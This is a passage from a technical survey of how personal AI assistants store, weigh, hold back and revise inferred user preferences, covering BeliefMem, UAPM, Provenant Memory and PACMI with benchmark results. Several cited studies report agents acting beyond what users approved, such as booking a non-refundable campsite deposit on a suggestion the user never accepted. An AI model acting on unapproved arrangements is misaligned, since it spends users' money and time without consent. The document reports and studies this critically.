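$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence. The idea is that a candidate stays in doubt only if every piece of evidence for it fails. If each refusal has a strength of 0.7, the probability goes from 0.70 to 0.91 and then to 0.97. That is much more confident than the count's 0.80. It also treats the refusals as independent, although three refusals in one busy week may all have the same cause.

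Contradiction has a much larger effect. If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, BeliefMem cuts the old candidate to 0.25, however much evidence it had, and archives the earlier value. Accepting one early call could therefore undo years of consistent refusals. The system treats the two conclusions as contradictory even if both could be true.

The probabilities aren't calibrated, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. A language model estimates the strength of each piece of evidence, new candidate explanations always start between 0.7 and 0.9, and the values for competing candidates don't have to add up to 1. The values are useful for ranking candidates, but an assistant shouldn't treat 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

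The ranking seems to work. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the correct conclusion ended up with the highest probability in 88% of cases, while a baseline that used raw frequencies did not reliably settle on it. When an agent doing simulated household tasks had false conclusions planted in its memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

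It is less clear how much the probabilities add to overall performance. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4 on LoCoMo with probabilistic memory and 22.6 without it. But Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 in its developers' report. The version of BeliefMem without probabilities was evidently a weak single-conclusion system, so the benefit of keeping several candidates is probably much smaller than 20 points.

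### Counting confirmations and contradictions

The formula in TEPA is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The starting point, Beta(1,1), treats every probability as equally likely and works as if the assistant had already seen one confirmation and one contradiction. Because of these two imaginary cases, three confirmations give 0.80 and not 1.

Counting this way works well for a stable preference but badly for one that changes, because it gives a refusal from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. After 20 confirmations, the estimate is $21/22$, or about 0.95. If the user then starts work at 8:00 and no longer minds early meetings, the estimate falls below 0.5 only after 21 contrary cases.

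A simple remedy is to multiply both counts by 0.9 before adding each new case. Twenty confirmations then add up to only 8.8, and six contrary cases after that bring the estimate to just under 0.5, with discounted counts of 4.67 for the rule and 4.69 against it.

However, the discount makes the assistant overreact to exceptions. If the user accepts one early meeting after 20 refusals, the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.91 with plain counting, but from 0.91 to 0.82 with the discount. The discounted counts can never add up to more than ten, so the estimate can't rise above 0.92, however many early meetings the user declines.

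Plain counting drops the rule after 21 contrary cases, discounted counting after six, and BeliefMem after one. None of these numbers is right in general, because each depends on a guess about how often a departure from a rule means the user has changed. Counting can't test that guess, because an exception and a real change both add 1 to the same total.

### Evidence that comes from the assistant itself

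An assistant should count only what the user did as evidence. Under the belief equation, an observation changes the belief only if it is more likely under one state of the user than under another. When the assistant declines a 9:00 request because of the stored rule, it does so whether or not the user minds early meetings. The two likelihoods are equal and cancel out, so a belief of 0.77 stays at 0.77. Counting the refusal as a confirmation would add evidence that doesn't exist and contribute to the self-confirming loop described earlier.

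The user's silence after the assistant declines a meeting supports the rule only if the user knows about the refusal, and even then the support is weak. For example, a user who reads a list of declined meetings every evening would probably object at some point if they wanted to attend them. The evidence field should therefore note who acted and whether the user saw it.

A memory system can also record the assistant's own suggestion as the user's preference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied what happens when an assistant suggests a standing arrangement and the user doesn't respond to it. In one case, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by the author over those read by celebrities, and the user ignored this and asked when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem then stored that the user "prefers author-narrated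 audiobooks" and cited as evidence a choice the user had never made. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested followed the supposed preference without checking.

This evidence field was worse than an empty one because it made the assistant's idea look like the user's decision. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had the same problem. When they kept an ignored suggestion in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

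Recording whether the user accepted a suggestion helps some models. In another case, the assistant offers to book campsites automatically, and again the user doesn't respond. Later, a booking requires a non-refundable $95 deposit. With the original memories, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen all asked the user first. When the memory also included the text of the old suggestion, all three booked the site. When it also included the fact that the user had never accepted the suggestion, DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking, but Gemini still made the booking.

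Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across their benchmark. They paired histories that differ only in whether the user accepted the suggestion, and counted a pair as correct only if the agent acted after acceptance and asked otherwise. When the memory contained just the suggestions, Qwen got 9% of pairs right and DeepSeek 7%. When it also recorded whether the user had accepted them, Qwen got 34% and DeepSeek 41%, while Gemini stayed near zero. In a separate test, letting DeepSeek reason before acting raised its result from 43% to 73% when the memory included this status, but only from 4% to 7% when it didn't.

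These were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may follow the marks more often. The study's "Grounding Layer" relies less on the model. It keeps a list of arrangements, recording who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which messages support the entry. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, the model identifies the relevant entry, and fixed rules then allow or block the action. With Qwen and LangMem, the layer cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. It improved results in all ten combinations of model and memory.

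Some of that improvement comes from the checks rather than the list. The researchers also tested a version that used the memory system MemOS, with the same rules and access to the original dialogue but no list. DeepSeek got 27% of the pairs right with this version and 44% with the list. Qwen got 36% with this version and 41% with the list, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The rules treat a suggestion as pending until the user accepts it, much as a memory store might keep a new inference out of use until it is confirmed. In real conversations, it can be hard to tell whether the user has accepted. Chen and colleagues examined 395 suggestions by assistants in a large collection of real chats. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of them without conditions. They went along with 41% without saying that they agreed, and didn't react to 24%. A user who goes along with an 11:00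 meeting today hasn't necessarily agreed to a rule about mornings.

### Letting confidence fade with age

Discounted counting forgets old evidence only when new cases arrive. If nobody requests an early meeting for two years, the estimate stays where it was. An assistant can instead reduce its confidence as time passes, for example with the formula

$$c \times 2^{-t/h},$$

where $c$ is the confidence when the assistant last saw evidence for the rule, $t$ is the time since then, and $h$ is the half-life, the time after which confidence has halved. With a half-life of 90 days, a confidence of 0.80 falls to 0.40 after three months and to 0.20 after six.

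The formula fails for permanent rules that the assistant rarely uses. Suppose the user mentions a nut allergy once, the assistant stores "never order food with nuts" with a confidence of 0.95, and the next food order comes a year later. By then, the formula has lowered the confidence to 0.06. If the assistant ignores rules below 0.3, it will have stopped applying this one after about five months. A trivial preference about coffee, however, stays near its original confidence because the user orders coffee every day. The formula measures how recently a topic came up, which has little to do with whether the rule is still true and nothing to do with how much harm a mistake would cause.

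BeliefMem avoids part of this problem by leaving the stored probability unchanged and using age only to rank records for retrieval. But the agent may then fail to retrieve an old record that it needs to protect someone. In the LoCoMo experiments, a record's ranking score halved at every step without an update. After ten such steps, an allergy record with a similarity of 0.9 to the request would score about 0.0009, while a barely relevant record with a similarity of 0.1, updated one step ago, would score 0.05.

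The belief equation handles age better than the half-life formula because it includes the chance that this particular preference has changed. For the calendar rule, a 5% chance of switching each month lowers a belief of 0.80 to 0.58 after a year without evidence. The belief drifts towards 0.5, meaning the assistant no longer knows whether the rule holds, whereas the half-life formula drifts towards zero, as if the rule had turned out to be false. For an allergy, the chance of change is close to zero, so the belief barely moves.

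Someone still has to set that chance for each kind of rule, though a rough sorting may be enough. Chen and colleagues made one for their benchmark, leaving out preferences that a user would be unlikely to revise, such as allergies, disability-related needs and religious dietary restrictions. An assistant could exempt the same kinds of rule from ageing. It should still keep the evidence for them, because it may have inferred an allergy from a single returned dish, which would make the rule doubtful from the start.

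## Waiting for more evidence before storing a rule

Suppose the calendar assistant has no rule about mornings yet, and the user declines an 8:30 team meeting without giving a reason. They may dislike early meetings, dislike this particular meeting, or have a dentist's appointment. The assistant can adopt a rule at once, discard the observation, or hold the possible rule back until more evidence arrives. *MRMS* (2026), a design for agent memory, favours the third option, so that an agent can "remember quickly without immediately believing permanently".

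| Choice | If the user does avoid early meetings | If the refusal was a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The assistant is right straight away | It turns away meetings that the user would have taken |
| Discard | The user keeps declining by hand, and every refusal looks like the first | Nothing is lost |
| Hold | The user declines a few more by hand | A useless note stays in storage |

Storing a wrong prohibition is the most serious of these errors because it can start the self-confirming loop described earlier. If the assistant waits to store the rule, early invitations still reach the user, and each answer adds evidence.

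### How often a single act signals a lasting change

In *Not Yet in the Profile*, Kim, Shah and Wang (2026) measured how often people return to their old behaviour after an apparent change. In a set of Amazon book ratings, they looked for ratings of three stars or fewer in a genre that the user had previously rated at least four on average. These made up 6.3% of all ratings. After 64% of them, the user gave the same genre four or five stars again within the next ten ratings, compared with 78% after a high rating.

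The second figure is needed to interpret the first. Even people who have just enjoyed a fantasy novel don't always rate another one highly within ten books, perhaps because they read something else. Suppose that users who have really gone off a genre never return to it in that time, and that all others return at the usual 78%. The share $c$ of low ratings that signal a real change then satisfies

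$$0.78\,(1-c) = 0.64,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.18$. A system that stored "no longer likes fantasy" after each low rating would be wrong about four times out of five. This is only a rough estimate. The true share is higher if people whose taste has changed still give an occasional high rating, and lower if those who give low ratings were harder to please all along.

First-time behaviour often recurs. In a film-tagging dataset, 23% of tags were new to the user, and 63% of these appeared again later, compared with 77% of tags already in use. In a set of online forum questions, 12% were in a community new to the user. Users returned to 55% of the new communities and 88% of the familiar ones. A system that discarded every first occurrence would therefore miss many lasting interests.

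Users also seem to differ in how often they return to an earlier preference. Among 833 book readers with at least two contrary low ratings, the middle half went back to high ratings after 50% to 80% of those low ratings. Some of this spread is chance, since a reader with only two such ratings can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. But if part of it reflects real differences between users, two refusals could justify a rule for someone who rarely declines anything and be weak evidence for someone who declines meetings all the time.

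### The Profile, the Buffer and the Rulebook

Kim and colleagues built UAPM (Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager), which can wait for more evidence before storing an interpretation. One language model, the task model, predicts what the user will do, and a second, the manager, maintains a memory with three parts.

The Profile contains claims with enough support to act on, and it is the only part the task model reads. Each claim is either general or situational, meaning it holds under a named condition. The Buffer contains unresolved interpretations, the evidence for and against them, and a note of what would settle them. The Rulebook contains criteria specific to the user, such as how much evidence a claim needs before it enters the Profile, or when conflicting behaviour should reopen an old claim.

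At each turn, the task model makes its predictions from the current Profile. The manager then compares them with what the user did and writes a list of actions. It can add, edit or delete entries in any of the three parts. It can also promote an entry, which removes it from the Buffer and puts a claim in the Profile. Whenever it adds, edits or promotes a claim in the Profile, it has to state the scope and cite the evidence. With the calendar user, the process might go like this:

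| What the user does | What the manager does | Resulting entry |
|---|---|---|
| Declines an 8:30 team meeting | Adds to the Buffer | May avoid meetings before 10:00, or may dislike the team meeting. An early invitation from someone else would help settle it. |
| Declines a colleague's 9:00 invitation | Edits the Buffer entry | May avoid meetings before 10:00 (two refusals, different meetings) |
| Takes a 9:00 call with an overseas client | Edits the Buffer entry | May avoid colleagues' meetings before 10:00 |
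| Declines another colleague at 9:30 | Promotes the entry to the Profile | Declines colleagues' meetings before 10:00 (situational) |
| Accepts afternoon meetings again after declining several in a deadline week | Deletes "may avoid afternoon meetings" from the Buffer and adds to the Rulebook | Don't count refusals made in deadline weeks |

If the manager had committed to a rule after the second refusal, the assistant would have stored "no meetings before 10:00" and turned the client away. UAPM's manager only decides where to keep each interpretation and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

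### Learning when to wait from what users did next

An obvious way to train the manager is to reward it when a new Profile improves the next predictions. Let $J(P; C)$ be the task model's error on a batch of interactions $C$ when it reads Profile $P$. The reward for changing the Profile from $P_{t-1}$ to $P_t$ is then

$$r_t = J(P_{t-1}; C_{t+1}) - J(P_t; C_{t+1}).$$

This reward can't teach the manager to wait. The task model never reads the Buffer, so an action that changes only the Buffer has $r_t = 0$, even if it prevents a mistake several turns later.

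However, the training data are recorded histories, so the researchers know what each user did next. They train a second model, the teacher, which is also given the rest of the history. As the manager writes its actions, the teacher rates the possible next words at each point, and training moves the manager's choices towards the teacher's. Training gives this guidance the same weight as the reward. If a recorded user declined one early meeting and later accepted several, the teacher should favour the Buffer over the Profile after that first refusal. Over many histories, the manager learns which kinds of evidence tend to prove reliable, and it can then work without access to later interactions. The researchers also instructed the teacher not to write down facts found only in those later interactions.

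The later interactions seem to help. When the teacher didn't have access to them, the average error on book ratings rose from 0.580 to 0.598 stars, and the score for forum answers fell from 0.416 to 0.385.

The training also makes the manager less likely to ignore its input. Kim and colleagues left out examples in which the right action was to do nothing, because a teacher trained on them left the Profile unchanged far too often. As a result, UAPM takes no action in at most 1.3% of turns and records almost everything somewhere.

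### What the Buffer and the Rulebook contribute

The researchers tested UAPM on all three kinds of data and retrained it each time they removed a part. The last two rows show results for the best competing method with a Profile of the same size, and for a task model that reads the user's whole history.

| Version | Book ratings, average error in stars | Film tags, correct | Forum answers, score from 0 to 1 |
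|---|---|---|---|
| UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| Without the Buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| Without the Rulebook | 0.604 | 48.5% | 0.397 |
| Without either | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| Best method of the same size | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
| Full history | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.443 |

The gains over the best competitor are modest. On film tags, the Buffer and the Rulebook each add less than half a percentage point alone, but together they add five points. On book ratings, using the Buffer without the Rulebook gives worse results than using neither, perhaps because the manager can store hypotheses but has no criteria for removing them. Some of the improvement comes from the extra space. When a plain notepad of the same total size replaced both parts, the manager got 50.4% of film tags right, and about half of the gain remained.

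The Buffer should matter most just after ambiguous evidence. In the interactions that followed a contrary low rating, removing the Buffer raised the error on books from 0.687 to 0.719 stars, about three times the overall difference. Removing it did about twice as much harm as it did overall on forum answers, but no more than it did overall on film tags. Giving each user somebody else's Rulebook made all the results worse (the book error rose to 0.602). This suggests that the criteria suit individual users, although a borrowed Rulebook may also clash with the user's own Profile and Buffer.

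The manager used the Buffer mainly as a record of evidence and promoted fewer hypotheses from it than its design suggests. On book ratings, it added 942 hypotheses to the Buffer and promoted only 21, and 739 were still there at the end. However, 199 changes to the Profile cited something in the Buffer. No history had more than 105 interactions, and an assistant that runs for years would need some way to clear out old hypotheses.

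Kim and colleagues trained only one manager per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their tests also leave out the self-confirming loop, because the user's response is recorded regardless of what the system predicted. Waiting probably helps a calendar assistant more than these results suggest.

### Fixed thresholds for promotion

A simpler method is to require the same fixed amount of evidence for every user. *RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile system for the video app Kuaishou that adds a new interest only if at least two videos in a batch of up to 50 support it. Confirming an existing interest takes less evidence, because a new entry takes up limited space in the profile.

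Jiang and colleagues required much more evidence before inferring the preferences of their synthetic social media users. Each explicit action in favour of a preference earned it one point, and each implicit action earned it half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed only three. They never inferred anything from a single skipped post, since the user may have been busy. They found these values by trial and error on very dense activity logs, and the same values would make little sense for a calendar.

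Suppose a user has nothing against early meetings but still declines one invitation in five for other reasons. The chance that they decline the first two early invitations is 4%, and the chance that they decline the first three is 0.8%. But if such invitations arrive once a fortnight, a threshold of three refusals delays a correct rule until four weeks after the first refusal, and a threshold of 20 delays it by 38 weeks. The percentages also assume that the refusals are independent, so the agent should count separate weeks or separate reasons where it can.

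A threshold can also apply to a confidence score. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, score how far each message departs from what the memory contains. A low score strengthens existing beliefs and a high one weakens them. A score between 0.2 and 0.6 creates a hypothesis, which becomes a fact when its confidence reaches 0.80. An inferred trait starts between 0.50 and 0.59, and each piece of support raises its confidence $w$ to

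$$w' = w + \eta\,(1-w),$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the evidence. Starting from 0.55, a hypothesis needs three pieces of support if each has a strength of 0.3, but only one with a strength of 0.6. A language model estimates that strength, so the threshold is fixed but the number of observations behind a promotion is not. The complete system beat its closest rival by one to two points on LoCoMo, a margin that doesn't isolate the value of holding hypotheses.

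Some designs don't count supporting observations. The admission rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a memory benchmark, accept a lasting preference only if the user stated or explicitly confirmed it. A single repetition, purchase or complaint is never enough. This excludes most mistaken inferences, but also nearly every learned rule. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes a system that promotes a rule when it helps predict success on tasks and demotes it when it no longer does. Those are rules for managing memory, similar to UAPM's Rulebook. But the same test could work for a rule about early meetings if the assistant predicted the user's answers without acting on them.

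Waiting can also change what the assistant stores. In an example from *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), a user searches for films with a rating of 6, and the system rejects "prefers moderately rated movies" for lack of evidence. After the user also chooses a compact rental car and a one-star hotel, the system accepts a broader preference for simple, budget-friendly options. That may be the right generalisation, though the user could have chosen both the car and the hotel for a single cheap trip.

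### Provisional and pending entries in documented systems

Some software developers have published designs with a holding stage. They explain how the stage should work but give no measurements of whether it prevents wrong rules.

Automation Anywhere's *Agent Memory Overview* describes the strictest version. The agent saves each possible memory as "pending" and doesn't use it until an administrator approves it. After seven days without a decision, the software rejects it automatically. An administrator can spot an inappropriate entry but will rarely know whether a particular user minds early meetings. The time limit also works poorly for rare events. If early invitations arrive once a fortnight, the pending memory of the first refusal expires before a second refusal can be compared with it. The system by Zhong and colleagues carries a similar risk, because an unsupported inference fades with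 every turn of conversation, whatever the topic.

MemberJunction's *Agent In-Flight Memory Writes* (2026), a design document for a software platform, lets an agent use a provisional note immediately instead of waiting for more evidence. If the note conflicts with an established one, the agent should follow the provisional note because it is newer. A background process later confirms, merges or archives it, and an unreviewed note expires after seven days. This makes sense for the document's own example, a user who says they don't like blue charts, but it would be a bad way to treat a guess based on one declined meeting.

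The same document reports a failure from live testing. To avoid duplicates, the software compared each new note with existing ones by similarity of meaning. When a user said never to use pie charts, only bar charts, the software mistook this correction for a repeat of an outdated note with the opposite preference. It discarded the correction and strengthened the old note. The developers now treat a note as a repeat only if its wording is the same as an older note's. Any system that counts supporting observations by similarity could make this mistake, because opposite statements such as "avoids early meetings" and "no longer avoids early meetings" are about the same topic.

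The AI agent OpenClaw stages short-term notes and considers them for long-term memory every night, according to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*. By default, a note needs a score of at least 0.75, three recalls and three different search queries, according to OpenClaw's *Memory*. Recalls measure how often a note came up in searches, not how often the user confirmed it. A mistaken note about early meetings would come up whenever a client asked for a 9:00 meeting, and could reach long-term memory that way.

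### The price of waiting

Waiting is harmful when the user really has changed. *TRACE* (2026) reports a case in which a user who once preferred familiar places and predictable outings later describes exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. The user then asks whether to buy tickets for a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule. The system had stored and retrieved both descriptions but never confirmed that the new one invalidated the old. The old preference stayed active and influenced the answer, which failed the evaluation.

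UAPM's results may show a slight form of the same drawback. Without the Buffer, its average error on book ratings was higher, but its score on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily was slightly better (0.908 against 0.915). Kim and colleagues suggest that committing early may avoid a few large errors but cause many small ones.

Waiting does the most harm when new evidence conflicts with a rule the assistant already has. If "no meetings before 10:00" is already in the Profile and the manager puts "may now accept early meetings" in the Buffer, the task model receives only the old rule, with no sign that it is in doubt, and the assistant keeps declining early meetings. The manager should then at least mark the old rule as contested, or the assistant could ask the user.

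An inference also can't help the user while it is hidden from the agent. If a user sends back a dish with nuts in it, a possible allergy recorded in the Buffer won't stop the assistant from ordering another. BeliefMem, by Liao and colleagues, does the opposite and shows the agent uncertain conclusions with their probabilities. Withholding this uncertainty from the agent lowered its score on LoCoMo from 42.4 to 28.5 and its success rate on simulated household tasks from 59.9% to 51.8%. Zhong and colleagues take a middle course by letting the agent retrieve low-confidence hypotheses but ranking them lower.

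Kim and colleagues didn't test a version in which the task model could read the Buffer, so we don't know whether hiding it improved their results. The better design probably depends on the model. Several of the models discussed earlier ignored correct marks in their memory, and a visible guess affects such a model much as a stored rule would. A model that follows the marks could check the next order for nuts after a single returned dish, without treating the allergy as established.

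## Keeping earlier versions so that a rule can be restored

Waiting for more evidence keeps many wrong rules out of memory, but some still get in, and a correction can also be wrong. Suppose the calendar user says, "I start earlier now, book me from 8:30," and the assistant replaces "no meetings before 10:00" with the new time. A week later the user writes, "Ignore what I said about 8:30, the new schedule fell through." This message doesn't mention 10:00, so the assistant can restore the old rule only if it still has that rule and can tell that 8:30 replaced it.

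### Four ways to store a changed rule

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) classifies memory stores by two design choices. The software can decide which value is current when new information arrives, or leave this to the model at each request. It can also keep or erase the old value. The table applies this classification to the change from 10:00 to 8:30.

| Store design | When the current value becomes fixed | What happens to 10:00 | What can go wrong |
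|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only archive | At each request | It stays, with nothing to mark it as old | The model follows 10:00, or resolves the same conflict differently each time |
| Overwriting store (Mem0) | On arrival | The software overwrites or deletes it | Nobody can undo a mistaken change |
| Time-stamped graph (Zep/Graphiti) | On arrival | It stays, with the dates between which it applied | The later value always wins, and no operation brings the old one back |
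| Commit and retain (Memory of Memory) | On arrival | It stays, with a link from the value that replaced it | A wrong value stays in force until something prompts a correction |

HabitusMem, which rewrites its records from the raw log at each request, belongs with the archives in this scheme. Mem0's place is less certain, because Qin and Lu tested version 1.0.1, which can add, update and delete facts, while Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, describes Mem0's memories as timestamped and versioned. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, Mem0 adopted a new value in only 12 of 140 cases, so its results are weak evidence of how well a reliable overwriting store would do.

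### The graph and its six operations

Qin and Lu's system, Provenant Memory, adopts a new value for a rule as soon as it arrives and keeps the old one. It stores each rule's history as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. An evidence node holds something the user said or did, with its source and time. A version node holds one value of the rule, such as "10:00", with its status and the period in which it applied. An operation node records a change, and a "tombstone" node marks a value as withdrawn. Links connect each version to its supporting evidence, the version it replaced and any competing alternative, and each tombstone to the version it withdraws.

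All versions of a rule share a key, such as "earliest meeting time", and the agent normally sees only the current version. When new information arrives, a language model extracts key-value pairs from it and picks one of six operations for each pair. Fixed code then applies the operations to the graph. In the table below, "resolve" starts from the result of "contest", and "revoke" starts from the result of "accept". The other operations start with 10:00 as the current value.

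| Operation | What the user does | Current value afterwards | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Declines another 9:00 invitation | 10:00, with one more piece of supporting evidence | Unchanged |
| Accept | Says "I start earlier now, book me from 8:30" | 8:30 | 10:00 becomes superseded |
| Contest | Takes a 9:00 call without comment | 10:00, marked as contested | 9:00 becomes an alternative |
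| Resolve | Says "yes, 9:00 is fine" | 9:00 | 10:00 becomes contradicted |
| Reject | Says "I never minded early meetings, those three clashed with the dentist" | No limit | 10:00 becomes contradicted |
| Revoke | Says "ignore what I said about 8:30" | 10:00 again | 8:30 becomes revoked |

"Contradicted" marks a value as wrong, not just out of date. HabitusMem has no such mark. After "contest", the agent still receives 10:00, but with a warning, which UAPM's hidden Buffer doesn't provide.

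The six operations don't cover everything that can happen to a user rule. If the user takes an early call as an exception for one client, the rule "no early calls" should stay as it is. But "no change" would also add that call to the evidence for the rule. "Resolve" marks the losing value as contradicted even if it was right until the user's habits changed. Developers could fix both problems by adding an operation for exceptions and letting the model choose the losing value's status. Choosing the right operation for a new case is much harder, and no store design does that by itself.

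### Rolling back to an earlier version

When the user withdraws the 8:30 start, the software ends the period in which 8:30 applied and adds a tombstone. It then follows the "supersedes" link from 8:30 to 10:00 and makes 10:00 current again. Each further withdrawal restores the version before that, and if there is no earlier version, the rule has no current value. The model only has to recognise the withdrawal, because the software reads the old value from the graph.

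An archive of separate notes does not record which note replaced which. In Qin and Lu's example, an agent records a client's budget as $30,000, updates the figure to $50,000, and a week later learns that $50,000 was an error. The archive still contains $30,000, but nothing identifies it as the figure that $50,000 replaced.

Automatic restoration can go wrong with user rules, though. If the user says "stop using my working hours", revoking the 8:30 rule would bring back the older 10:00 rule, when the user wanted neither. The assistant has to distinguish undoing the last change from withdrawing the rule altogether. A restored rule may also be out of date. If the 8:30 rule lasted a year, the user may no longer care about mornings, so the 10:00 rule should come back as provisional, and the assistant should perhaps check it with the user at the next early request.

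### Results on changed, retracted and conflicting facts

Qin and Lu ran their tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Several concern the locations of objects in a simulated household, and none concern rules inferred from a user's behaviour.

In one test, an object moves between one and eight times while four other objects also move, and the question is where the first object is now. Provenant Memory updated each location as the events arrived. The archive kept every event as text, retrieved the ten most similar to the question, and left the model to work out their order. The table gives the share of correct answers in 140 cases.

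| Moves | Provenant Memory | Archive | Archive with numbered events | Only the right object's events, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% | 80% | 99% |
| 8 | 100% | 25% | 64% | 94% |

The archive's search almost always found the relevant events, so the low scores come from the model's difficulty ordering them. Numbering the events by arrival helped a lot, but the model still made many mistakes after eight moves. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes.

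Few users change a rule eight times. When a rule changed only once, all the methods scored 100%. When the researchers described that single change less directly, the archive did slightly better than Provenant Memory (96.4% against 92.9%), because converting the description to a structured record lost some information. Determining a rule's current value as soon as new information arrives therefore matters mainly for rules that change repeatedly.

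Another test resembles the 8:30 example. The system receives a false report that an object has moved, and later a message that withdraws the report without repeating the original location. Provenant Memory restored the original location in every case where it had recorded the false move. When the researchers set the same system to delete replaced values, it restored none, which was inevitable because the original location appeared nowhere else.

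The archive recovered the original location in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came directly after the error, and in 92.0% when 32 other events came between them. Rollback was thus only modestly better than rereading the text. Graphiti recovered none, although it still held the original location in every case, because it treated the withdrawal as another fact and had no way to restore the old one. A store that hides old values from the agent therefore needs an operation to restore them.

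Qin and Lu also tested open conflicts, in which two reports give different locations for an object and nothing shows which is newer or more reliable. A later check then establishes the right location. Provenant Memory flagged the conflict every time before the check, and the model gave the right location in 97.9% of cases after it. With the archive, the model flagged the conflict almost as often (96.4%) but was right only 57.1% of the time after the check. Graphiti usually let one report replace the other on arrival and scored 39.3%.

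On a benchmark with long lists of facts, where later entries silently override earlier ones, much of the benefit came from knowing the order of the entries. A plain numbered list did about as well as Provenant Memory on questions about a single fact (90% to 94%, against 88% to 95% for Provenant Memory). Provenant Memory did better on questions that required several facts in a row, scoring 41% against 14% on the shortest list and 21% against 10% on one ten times as long, but the difference on the longest list was too small to be reliable. A calendar assistant often has to combine facts in this way, for example a client's country, the time difference and the user's rule about mornings.

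The small model also makes some competitors look worse than they are. Graphiti answered 15% of the single-fact questions on the shortest list when it used Qwen3-4B to extract facts, and 77% when it used a 35-billion-parameter model.

### Worse results on ordinary conversation

Provenant Memory did worse when it had to extract facts from natural conversation. LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, includes 78 questions about facts that the user later changed. Each history contains about 48 sessions. The last column of the table covers the 54 questions for which the judge could identify an outdated answer.

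| What the answering model receives | Correct answers | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 69.2% | 24.1% |
| Original messages, without the superseded ones | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| Provenant Memory, small model extracts the facts | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| Provenant Memory, larger model extracts the facts | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| The same, with looser matching of keys | 57.7% | 13.0% |

The small model often missed facts that the user mentioned in passing. In one history, a figure changes from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the model extracted neither figure. The larger model extracted both, but it kept creating new names for the same attribute. It filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 keys, so most new values were never matched with the old ones they should have replaced. Looser matching paired more of them but lowered accuracy.

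Either failure could happen with the remark "I'm at my desk by eight these days." The 10:00 rule would then stay current, with nothing to show that it was in doubt.

The method with the fewest outdated answers compares values when a question is asked, so it doesn't need to settle them as messages arrive. For each question, the software retrieves the original messages, asks the model whether any two give different values for the same attribute, and drops the older one if they do. This works badly for questions that require counting, such as how many films the user has watched, because each new film looks like an update. Using the method on all such questions in the benchmark cut accuracy from 29.3% to 15.2%. An assistant that counts refusals of early meetings as evidence for a rule could lose that evidence in the same way.

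### Conclusions that depended on a withdrawn rule

Replacing a rule doesn't undo what followed from it. Suppose the assistant concluded from the 10:00 rule that the user keeps early mornings for writing, and blocked 8:00 to 10:00 in the calendar every day. The user now wants meetings from 8:30, and the assistant updates the rule, but the blocks remain and still prevent early meetings. Qin and Lu's tests don't cover this problem, since their graph connects a value to the evidence behind it but not to the conclusions drawn from that value.

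Truth maintenance systems were an early solution, dating from the 1970s. Doyle's 1979 system recorded a justification for each belief. When a belief lost its justification, the program marked it "out" and then checked everything that depended on it. A belief with another valid justification stayed "in". De Kleer's 1986 version recorded the sets of assumptions under which each belief holds, so a program could work with several sets at once.

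Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to agent memories written in ordinary language. A language model first identifies any stored memory that new evidence directly replaces. The software marks that memory as "superseded", then follows the links to whatever depended on it. A claim that the memory supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". Everything else stays "active". In the calendar example, the 10:00 rule would be superseded, the conclusion about writing would need verification, and the daily blocks would be historical only.

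These states affect which memories the agent sees, but none of them deletes a memory. For questions about the present, the software adds 0.12 to a memory's ranking score if the memory is active and 0.04 if it needs verification, and subtracts 0.10 if it is historical and 0.22 if it is superseded. For questions about the past, the software favours the old memories instead.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six stored memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. One question is about the present, one is about the past, and one wrongly assumes that the old fact still holds. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the best competitor, a system modelled on A-Mem, made 29. The whole difference came from the questions with the false assumption.

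However, little of this improvement seems to come from tracing dependencies. PACMI also checks each question for an outdated assumption and warns the answering model about it. Without this check, errors on the 100 questions with a false assumption rose from 3 to 50. When the researchers kept the check but stopped the software from marking dependent memories, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.057$). Each case had only six memories, and the model's input had room for five entries, so it contained most of the relevant information anyway. Tracing dependencies might matter more in a memory store with thousands of records.

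The test also supports keeping old versions. A system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, compared with 100% for PACMI.

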